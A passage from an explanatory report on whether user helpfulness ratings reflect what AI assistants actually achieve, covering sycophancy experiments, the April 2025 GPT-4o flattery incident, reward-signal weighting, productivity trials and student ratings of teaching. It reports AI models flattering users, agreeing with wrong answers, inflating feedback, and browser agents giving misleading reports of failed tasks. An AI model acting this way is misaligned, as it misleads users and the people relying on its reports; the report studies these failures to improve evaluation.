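| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

All four versions had about the same knowledge, but they differed greatly in how well they kept to correct answers when challenged. The accuracy-first version would be much more likely than the others to correct a student who insisted that 14/3 was right.

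Another 200 people each discussed three political topics with one of the versions and then rated it on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version's average ratings were lower than the default's by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction.

Naveed and Fain found that instructions that kept the model accurate under pressure also made it less popular in ordinary discussion. This doesn't show that users marked down correct answers, because the researchers measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. The people who gave the ratings had discussed whether to ban single-use plastics, adopt a four-day working week and moderate social media more strictly. These questions have no agreed answer, so the assistant had little chance to show that it was right. The researchers also can't say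 whether people objected to the disagreement itself or to the way the assistant expressed it. This distinction matters for tutors, because a developer could soften the wording of a correction without withdrawing it.

The version of the assistant made no detectable difference to the quality of the final emails. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, the accuracy-first and default groups differed by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.18). The assignments may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and an AI judge marked the emails. But anyone choosing between the versions on approval ratings alone would have expected a large difference in value that the emails didn't show.

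The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the default version, so adding flattery doesn't always raise approval. The default may have left little room for improvement, because it already averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and tended to agree with users. On three tests where a neutral assistant would match the user's stated opinion half the time, the default matched it 72% to 80% of the time.

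The default version also adjusted its criticism to what users said about a piece of work. Naveed and Fain asked for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user. In the cases where an AI judge saw a difference, the default's feedback became more positive 79.5% of the time when the user claimed to have written the work, and 94.7% of the time when the user claimed to like it very much. For the accuracy-first version, feedback became more positive about 65% of the time with either remark. A student who says "I wrote this" when sharing an essay may therefore get kinder comments than the essay deserves, and may rate them highly for that reason.

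### How the wording of the question changes the result

Neither of these two studies collected helpfulness ratings. People can find an assistant respectful or satisfying without thinking it helped them. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked about several of these qualities separately and included a neutral chatbot, which presented different perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. All the chatbots had the same instructions on tone and formatting.

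In one of their experiments, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. The chatbots had no labels and appeared in random order. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were not significantly more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say that theirs gave the most useful advice.

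The participants' answers show that useful advice doesn't explain why the sycophantic chatbot was more popular than the others. The researchers conclude that people didn't choose it for the quality of its advice, which goes slightly too far. Some participants may well have chosen it because they thought its advice was the most useful, just as some of those who chose the neutral chatbot thought its advice was.

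Another of their experiments supports this more directly. Participants talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot and rated the kinds of support they received. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.73 standard deviations higher for validating them and recognising their strengths, and 0.54 higher for understanding and care. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance.

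However, agreement did raise the rating when the researchers asked how helpful the conversations were. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, most participants had 12 conversations with an assigned chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently rated the conversations as more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging one did. This is the closest of these results to an ordinary helpfulness rating, and it suggests that people count feeling understood as part of being helped.

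Researchers can reduce this effect by asking a narrower question, such as "Did this answer show you where you went wrong?" Students who are asked "How helpful was this answer?" can reward the encouragement as well as the explanation. They may still be mistaken about whether an answer showed them their error. The effect may also be smaller for schoolwork. Ibrahim and colleagues chose personal topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, so that uncritical support would matter. In algebra, a student whose chatbot agrees with a wrong answer may discover the mistake when the teacher marks the homework.

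Paid raters may be less open to flattery than users. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters explained their choices in writing, and Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort 6,618 of the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned features such as friendliness or persuasiveness, and 1.4% mentioned that an answer agreed with the prompt's views or matched its writing style. The guidelines discouraged raters from rewarding confidence or agreement by requiring them to prefer answers that challenged false assumptions in the prompt and answers that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer.

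These percentages understate the role of presentation. The 5.9% excludes explanations that discussed how well written (38.0%) or well structured (13.5%) an answer was, because the researchers counted both as part of quality. The raters were also judging answers to other people's prompts, so any flattery wasn't aimed at them. And people can only report the influences they notice, so a worker in Hosking and colleagues' experiment was unlikely to write that confident wording had discouraged them from checking the facts.

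### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings influenced both the training of OpenAI's failed update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the decision to release it. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory, more recent data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

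A small shift in the balance between two signals can change which answer training favours. Suppose the student insists that 14/3 is right, and the chatbot can either correct the student or agree. The numbers here are invented:

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with weights of 70% and 30% | Total with weights of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the student | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
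| Agrees with the student | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

With the original weights, the correction gets the higher combined score, so training makes corrections more likely. With equal weights, the agreeing answer scores higher, even though each signal's ratings of the two answers are unchanged. The thumbs signal may still be useful for most prompts. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

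The updated model did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI decided to release the update based on the good test results, despite the testers' vague warning.

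OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. The testers' unease was valuable because they were comparing the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

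The thumbs signal probably contributed to the sycophancy, but this is not proven, because OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the signal and checked whether the sycophancy disappeared. OpenAI thinks several changes played a part. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and hold back a model with behavioural problems even if its A/B results are good.

### Why a rating means less once a model is trained to raise it

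A measure becomes less reliable when people start using it as a target, which economists call Goodhart's law. A helpfulness rating that is a good guide to the quality of ordinary answers can become a poor one once a chatbot has been trained to earn high ratings, even if raters apply the same standards.

Suppose a rating is the sum of an answer's quality and its agreeableness, which vary independently. Before training, quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and agreeableness has one of 0.3. Quality then accounts for 1² ÷ (1² + 0.3²), or about 92%, of the variance in ratings, so a higher rating usually means a better answer. Training removes most of the bad answers, which reduces the standard deviation of quality to 0.2. If agreeableness still varies as much as before, quality now accounts for only 0.2² ÷ (0.2² + 0.3²), or about 31%, of the variance, and most of the difference between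 a 4 and a 5 comes from agreeableness.

Further training makes this worse, because some ways of raising a rating are easier than others. Once an explanation of 3(x − 2) = 12 is fully correct, the chatbot can't make it more correct, but it can always add another compliment. If compliments raise the reward model's score even slightly, adding them is the easiest way left to increase it. For the same reason, the weak link between length and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 doesn't guarantee that a model trained on those ratings will keep its answers short. The link was measured on the answers that raters saw, and training can push a model towards much longer answers than any of those.

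Hosking and colleagues found early evidence that training on human ratings may make a chatbot sound more confident. They compared Llama 2, a Meta model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a Cohere model that was also trained on preference scores, but by a different method. When raters gave the two models' answers the same quality score, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The researchers call the evidence preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. A proper test would train copies of one model with and without human ratings, then compare how confident they sounded and how often they were wrong.

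Developers can limit the damage by adding rewards that a chatbot can't earn by agreeing with the user, such as one for correct algebra. They can also keep at least one measure of quality out of training, and stop training when ratings keep rising but that measure doesn't. Amazon's training recipe for *Rufus-Air* reflects a similar concern by leaving preference scores until the last stage. A sudden fall in user approval is still a good reason to look for a fault, but a rise needs checking against a measure that approval didn't influence.

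## Do ratings track what people get done with an assistant?

A task-based measure records what a person or an assistant gets done, such as how many questions they answer correctly or how long a job takes. An assistant can't directly raise such a score by complimenting the user, so the score is a useful check on helpfulness ratings. For example, a student who substitutes x = 6 into 3(x − 2) = 12 gets 12 on the left side whether or not they liked the explanation. But task-based measures also miss things, so a rating that disagrees with a task score isn't always wrong.

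### What task-based measures leave out

| Measure | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether an answer is right | Whether the user understood it or could use it |
| Completion | Whether the result meets a fixed list of requirements | Anything the user wanted that isn't on the list |
| Time | How long the job took | How good the result was, how tiring the work was, and whether it was worth doing |
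| Quality against a professional's work | Whether the result is at least as good as a professional's | How close the failures came to being acceptable |

Researchers can apply any of these to an assistant working alone or to a person using it. Assisted performance is how well a person does while the assistant is available.

Time saved can be a misleading measure because people who have an assistant may choose different work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. Building it without AI would have taken much longer, so the time saved is large, but the dashboard may matter little to the project. Counting output has a similar problem, since a programmer can produce more lines of code without getting more done.

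In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues introduced a test of AI agents (systems that carry out a job with little supervision) on real paid freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

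An agent can't earn a high score on this index just by sounding helpful. But a result that needs ten minutes of corrections counts the same as a useless one. The agents also work alone, so the index doesn't measure how much a person would get done with their help.

### Programmers and a model they disliked

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others used one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how long each task took and whether the code worked. They also recorded how often participants accepted the suggested code, and asked them to rate the model's helpfulness from 1 to 10.

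People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. These are the results for the three types of model that the researchers tested in both forms:

| Model | Time per task compared with no AI | Code suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 4.2 |

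Mozannar and colleagues tested too few models to support their conclusion that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance, especially as GPT-3.5 came first in every column. The mismatch comes from CodeLlama-34b, which people liked least although they seemed to work faster with it. Its 64-second saving could be due to chance (p = 0.12). However, people who used its chat version finished tasks 22.8% faster than those who used the chat version of CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), which is some evidence that the 34b model was more useful.

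The participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Of those who used it for autocomplete, 54% complained that it lacked context, for example by suggesting code in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the other models. The delay had no significant effect on participants' performance, but it was annoying, and users can reasonably give a low rating for that.

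The task measures didn't fully agree with each other either. Some models saved time, but none significantly increased the number of tasks people completed, so a researcher who measured only completion would have missed the time savings.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known mismatch between belief and result comes from a randomised trial at METR. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and each job was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid the use of AI.

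Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time per job by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. With so few developers, the true increase could be anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% increase contradicts their belief that AI had saved them time.

The developers were fairly good at predicting how long individual jobs would take. Their predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they did each job only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't compare the two times for the same job. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking what the AI had produced. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have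 made the time seem shorter.

The researchers asked how much time AI had saved, not how helpful it was. A developer who valued the lower effort could have rated the AI very helpful without being mistaken. The trial therefore shows that people can misjudge how much time an assistant saves them, which is one important reason for calling it helpful.

The slowdown itself is out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks now took the original developers 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because developers' opinions of AI had started to bias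 the measurement. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, probably those where AI would have saved the most time. Those who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a newer pilot, did not ask anyone to give up AI. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and all of them spent eight hours trying to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two assistants on identical work, as a rating study might, but it does not estimate how either compares with using no AI.

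Workers report much larger gains than the second experiment found. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the typical respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast, and between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. But the survey and the experiments covered different people, tasks and tools, so the difference between their results doesn't show how wrong the workers were. The 2025 trial was the only study METR knew of that had compared opinions with measured results for the same people.

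### Imagined savings on simple tasks

People make a similar mistake with tasks as small as adding 27 and 56. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 498, 1,601 and 592 people in the United States. The tasks included naming an Olympic medallist, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message, and each took less than five minutes without AI.

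In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take and how much mental effort they would need. A separately recruited sample of 1,001 people did the tasks, and chance decided whether they worked alone or with GPT-4o. (The samples overlapped by 307 people.) Those who did the tasks reported their effort on a seven-point scale:

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
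| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Reported effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could easily be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than people without it. The predictions for working alone were fairly accurate, but people greatly underestimated how long it takes to use a chatbot. Just writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take.

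These are differences between group averages, so they don't show how wrong any one person was. Before comparing times, the researchers also removed wrong and poor answers, which made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% from people with AI. The assistant may therefore have prevented some mistakes that aren't reflected in the times. AI did make the tasks feel easier, although by less than people had predicted.

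A little experience with AI didn't correct the mistake. In the third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose to use it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, while people who had done the first two alone chose it for 27.7%. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about seven seconds longer. The researchers tested people only minutes after they used AI, so longer experience could have a different effect. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial had typically used AI for tens or hundreds of hours, and they were still wrong about the time it saved them.

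### Completed tasks that disappoint and failed tasks that seem done

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared task completion with satisfaction for AI agents that use a web browser. It tested nine models on 74 tasks, such as comparing products, booking a stay or sending an email. A language model, GPT-5.6-terra, simulated the users by playing 44 invented characters, who made the requests in their own words, answered the agent's questions and rated the outcome from 1 to 5. These ratings can illustrate how completion and satisfaction differ, but they can't show how often this happens with real people.

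When an agent fully completed a character's request, it got the top rating only 62.7% of the time, and a rating of 3 or lower 25.9% of the time. One reason is that the completion score depended on the original task, while the characters had their own wishes and circumstances, so an agent could meet every listed requirement and still give an answer that didn't suit the character.

Simulated users also mistook failures for successes. In 800 runs, an agent failed at a task that required it to change something on a website. In 56% of these runs, the users believed the agent had succeeded. The figure fell to 27% after they saw what had changed on the site.

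In some of these cases, the completion score was wrong. One simulated user wanted to hire a freelancer and asked to confirm a fixed price before anything was sent. The agent stopped before sending the offer, so the automatic check recorded a failure, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. In other cases, the agent's final message misreported what it had done. Li and colleagues excluded the stops that users had requested. Among the remaining runs that had lost points on such tasks, average satisfaction was 3.47 with a misleading message and 3.13 without one. So a high rating for a task marked as failed can mean that the agent did what the user wanted, or that the user believed a false report.

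### Good answers that don't lead to good results

Even an accurate assistant may not help much if users leave out important information or don't act on its answers. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in Britain. Doctors wrote ten descriptions of a person with symptoms, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to decide what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult one of three chatbots or to use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

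When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

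The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% when they worked alone, partly because people left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those.

More information got lost between the chatbot's answer and the user's decision. Relevant conditions came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in only about one-third of people's final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

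The models also made mistakes. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Newer models may ask better questions and give more consistent advice, but a test of the model alone wouldn't show whether people use that advice well. Replacing the participants with simulated users didn't solve this problem either, because the models scored higher with simulated users than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

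The same thing can happen in a maths lesson. A student may type only "Why is 14/3 wrong?" without giving the equation, or may receive a perfect explanation and just copy the last line. An annotator who rated the text of the answer would miss both problems. The student might miss them too, since people can't mark down a wrong suggestion if they can't tell that it's wrong.

### When ratings and results agree

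Ratings and results sometimes agree. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and click on any that reached a dangerous level. Before each scene, participants were briefed on some of the problems to come, and then a voice assistant gave them alerts. One version of the assistant named every problem in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. The other used shorter alerts for problems that the participant could identify from the briefing, which left more time for the unexpected ones.

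People with the second version caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for people with the first. They also rated their assistant helpful after 92.9% of the scenes, compared with 83.8%. Each person used only one version and didn't know that another existed, so they weren't choosing a favourite. Higher ratings went with better results when the two groups were compared, but this doesn't show that the individuals who gave the highest ratings caught the most problems. To find out, a researcher would need to compare ratings and results scene by scene.

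The participants never saw a score, but they could probably tell how well the assistant was doing. When they heard an alert, they could look at the number and see that it was dangerous, and they could also notice dangerous numbers the assistant hadn't mentioned. The first version gave neither a briefing nor an alert for 29.9% of problems, compared with 2.9% for the second.

The ratings matched what people did during the scene but not what they could report afterwards. When asked which numbers had become dangerous, the two groups were about equally accurate. This matters more for students, who have to remember what the chatbot explained, than for someone monitoring drones, who may not need to remember each alert.

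Ratings and results agreed less closely for the cooking and home repair assistant that Ferreira and colleagues studied. Users who finished a task gave higher ratings on average, but users' progress predicted their ratings only weakly. Finishing a recipe is easy to notice, so ratings may not follow results even when users can see them.

Ratings are probably most accurate when users can quickly see whether the assistant has succeeded. The drone monitors could check an alert within seconds. METR's developers and the people doing small tasks had to compare what happened with how the same job would have gone the other way, which they never saw. The people with imaginary patients never found out whether their advice would have worked. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated users often changed their minds about whether a task was done once they saw the website. This fits the explanation, although a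 language model's reactions are weak evidence about people's.

One good example of agreement isn't enough to prove the explanation, and the drone task was unusually easy to judge because everyone knew exactly what they were supposed to catch. A direct test would have people use an assistant for a task they find hard to judge, then show a randomly chosen half of them their results before they rate the assistant. If visible success matters, that half's ratings should match their results more closely than the other half's.

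The student can put 14/3 back into the equation, get 8 instead of 12, and know at once that the answer is wrong. A rating may therefore be a fair guide to whether the chatbot's explanation led to the right answer, but the student has no equally quick way to check whether they could solve the next equation alone.

### Why collect ratings at all?

Task-based measures are often expensive. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour for about 490 hours of work in its 2025 trial, or roughly $74,000. It also paid about 70% of the 349 people in its survey an average of $200 each, or about $49,000. Helpfulness ratings take users a second, require no payment, and can cover any question they ask.

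Ratings also cover requests that have no correct answer. Yu and colleagues could time how long people took to write a thank-you message, but the time doesn't measure whether the message was warm or awkward. The same is true of advice on a difficult friendship or five ideas for a history project. A developer could ask experts to judge such answers, but their judgments would also be ratings, and they would know less than the user about what the user wanted.

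Users can report things that task scores miss, such as whether an answer was confusing, slow or tiring to read. In the study by Yu and colleagues, people who used AI saved almost no time, but their reported effort was 0.62 points lower. An office worker filling in a dull form may reasonably call the lower effort helpful, even if it would not benefit a student. Ratings can also show that a task score was badly chosen, as when an agent failed the official check because it had stopped where the user asked.

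People who have just finished a task can say how hard it felt, but they can only guess how much time an assistant saved, because they don't know how long the task would have taken without it. A questionnaire for students would therefore do better to ask "Which step was unclear?" than "How much faster did you finish?" A trial that measures time with and without the assistant is a better way to answer the second question.

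## Why might a student find an answer helpful and learn little from it?

When students rate a chatbot's answer, they know how their homework went with its help (assisted performance) and how much they feel they have learned (perceived learning). But they haven't yet taken the test that teachers usually use to measure what students can do later without the chatbot (the learning outcome).

### Tonight's homework and next week's test

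The student who got x = 14/3 had multiplied only the x by 3, turning 3(x − 2) into 3x − 2. If next week's test includes 4(x − 3) = 20, the same mistake would give 4x − 3 = 20 and x = 23/4 instead of the correct x = 8.

With the worked solution, the student can copy x = 6 into tonight's homework within a minute. Each line follows from the one before, so the explanation seems clear, and the student gives it a 5. But the solution already multiplies both terms, so the student doesn't have to decide to do it. In the test, the student has to make that decision alone and may fall back on the old habit.

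The guiding question makes the student work out that the 3 also multiplies the 2, write 3x − 6 = 12 and correct the answer. This might take ten minutes and feel like being stuck, so the student gives the question a helpfulness rating of 3. If the question works, though, the student has practised the step that the test requires.

How much a student learns from either answer depends on what they do with it. A student who can't see what the question is getting at may give up and learn nothing. Another may learn from the worked solution by explaining each line to themselves and then redoing the problem from memory. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, cite research in which explaining worked examples in this way improved learning with algebra tutors. Both this student and one who only copies the last line may rate the solution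 5, because they are rating the answer and not how they used it.

### Why learning can feel like failing

Students often judge how much they have learned by how smoothly an explanation goes. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier laboratory study that compared two versions of a five-minute video lecture. The lecturer spoke fluently in one version, but avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly in the other. Students who saw the unclear version expected to remember less, but they remembered just as much.

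Working on a problem before seeing the solution has the opposite effect, because it shows students what they don't understand. They may feel they are doing badly even though the effort is making them think harder about the material. Beginners are especially likely to misread this feeling, because judging whether you understand a rule takes much of the same knowledge as using it. A student who doesn't know that the 3 multiplies both terms can't tell that this is what they are missing.

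Difficulty doesn't teach anything by itself. The students who watched the unclear lecturer found the lecture harder to follow but remembered no more than the others. A guiding question is useful if the student's effort goes into the algebra rather than into working out what the chatbot meant.

### Physics students who learned more and felt they had learned less

Deslauriers and colleagues tested these ideas in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week, they randomly divided the students into two groups for two lessons. One group had an active class on static equilibrium while the other had a lecture, and the groups swapped for the lesson on fluids. 149 of the 157 students completed the study.

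Both kinds of class used the same slides, handouts and example problems. In the lectures, an experienced instructor solved the problems as fluently as possible while the students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions, and then they saw the same full solution. This resembles the choice between giving a worked solution and asking a guiding question, except that students in the active classes always got the solution afterward.

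After each lesson, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The person who wrote the test had seen only a list of learning objectives, and the instructors hadn't seen the test, so neither could tailor their work to the other's.

After the active classes, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but 0.56 lower on the feeling of learning. That test gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 68th percentile. Anyone who chose between the two methods based on students' opinions would have picked the less effective one.

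The researchers interviewed 17 of the students. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, 14 mentioned frustration and confusion, and 16 found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow. None complained about working in groups.

To find out why, the researchers looked at how students rated the instructor. Students who agreed that the instructor "was effective at teaching" reported 0.51 standard deviations more learning, and once the researchers controlled for this rating, the type of class no longer made a significant difference to the feeling of learning. They treat the rating as a measure of fluency because students in further interviews associated it mainly with clear explanations, good organisation and a smooth flow. But students might have rated the instructor as effective because they felt they had learned a lot.

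Deslauriers and colleagues describe a negative correlation between feeling and learning, which applies to the comparison between the two kinds of class. Among students at the same lecture, those who felt they had learned most had not necessarily learned least, and students who began with more knowledge of physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately. Students took the test at the end of the same lesson, so nobody knows how much of the advantage would have remained a week later.

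Other studies of active teaching have had mixed results. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Students who took part in an experiment and analysed their own data showed more knowledge and confidence than those who used ready-made data, but were no more satisfied. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students felt they had learned more in the active sessions, the opposite of the Harvard result. The researchers suggest that more advanced students may be better judges of their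 own learning.

Good teaching can therefore be popular, and a low rating is no evidence that a chatbot is teaching well. Teachers may also be able to change how students feel about the effort. In a later course, a physics instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of the semester explaining why active classes can feel less effective than they are. By the end, over 65% of students said their opinion of active learning had improved. The researchers describe no comparison group, so some of this change might have happened anyway. But a chatbot could easily explain in a sentence why it is asking a question instead of giving the answer.

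### Do students learn more from teachers they rate highly?

Nearly every university in North America asks students to rate their teachers, so there is far more evidence about these ratings than about ratings of AI tutors. The best studies use large courses in which different teachers teach parallel classes and all the students sit the same exam. If students learn more from highly rated teachers, the classes with the highest-rated teachers should get the best average marks. In 1981, an influential review of such studies by Peter Cohen found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and marks.

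Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017, *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*) combined 97 of these studies from 51 articles and found an average correlation of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.31). But most of the studies were small, many with fewer than ten classes, and the small ones tended to have the largest correlations. A correlation must be at least about 0.88 to be statistically significant in a study of five classes, but only about 0.28 in a study of 50. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly have very high correlations. When Uttl and colleagues corrected for this in several ways, their estimates fell to between 0.08 and 0.12.

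Most students also weren't randomly assigned to their classes. If more able or motivated students gather in one class, they may raise both marks and ratings there, whatever the teacher does. In the 34 studies that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, the average correlation was 0.16. Correcting for study size lowered the estimate to between −0.06 and 0.08.

Uttl and colleagues conclude that students don't learn more from teachers with higher ratings. The evidence makes a strong link between ratings and learning very unlikely, but a weak one is still possible. Teachers who follow the same syllabus may differ little in how much their students learn, in which case chance differences between classes could hide a real link.

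The main reply is that the ratings measure something other than learning. In *Making Sense of Today’s Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching (SET)*, Graf (2024) answers a later article by Uttl by noting that effective teaching can mean good test results, good teaching methods or satisfied students. Graf argues that universities now put satisfaction first, so they can defensibly use ratings in decisions about teachers' careers. Graf also thinks this priority helps explain why grades have risen and workloads have fallen, since both make students more satisfied. Even if Graf is right, this gives universities no reason to treat the ratings as evidence of learning.

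Ratings may track learning better when they ask about something specific. *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research* (Benton and Li, 2019) describes a study of one university course in which students rated their own progress. Their ratings for the course's two most important objectives correlated positively with marks in four of five exams, but their ratings for ten less relevant objectives didn't. Benton and Li work for the IDEA Center, whose products include student rating forms, and Benton co-wrote the study.

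This result is compatible with that of Uttl and colleagues because it compares students within one course rather than teachers. A strong student may know that they are doing well whoever teaches them. Students who rate a course at the end of term may also have seen some of their marks. A student who rates an explanation of an equation seconds after reading it has much less evidence of how much they have learned.

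### 3,869 ratings from programming students

Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, compared students' ratings of an AI tutor's feedback with what the students did next. The data came from an introductory programming course of about 1,000 students per semester at the University of California, Berkeley. Whenever a student's program failed a test, the tutor gave feedback, and the student could revise and resubmit the program as often as they liked.

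The researchers analysed 10,235 submissions for ten programming problems. The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025, both based on GPT-4. The first had general instructions to guide the student's next steps. The second checked the student's program against the instructors' list of common misconceptions, then wrote feedback about any it found.

A different model, GPT-4.1, judged the feedback by eight teaching criteria. It also compared each program with the student's next version and assessed whether each sentence of feedback had influenced the changes and whether the student had applied it correctly. Students used more of the second tutor's feedback in all five assignments. In the first assignment, an average of 82.5% of the second tutor's sentences influenced the next version, compared with 67.3% of the first tutor's. Students applied the second tutor's feedback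 correctly more often in the first two assignments and slightly less often in the fourth, with no clear difference in the third and fifth. Because different students took the course each year, these differences may not all be due to the tutor.

Students rated 3,869 pieces of feedback, or about 38% of the total, on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Helpful, all fixed |
| 4 | Helpful, not all fixed |
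| 3 | Not helpful but made sense |
| 2 | Not helpful and did not make sense |
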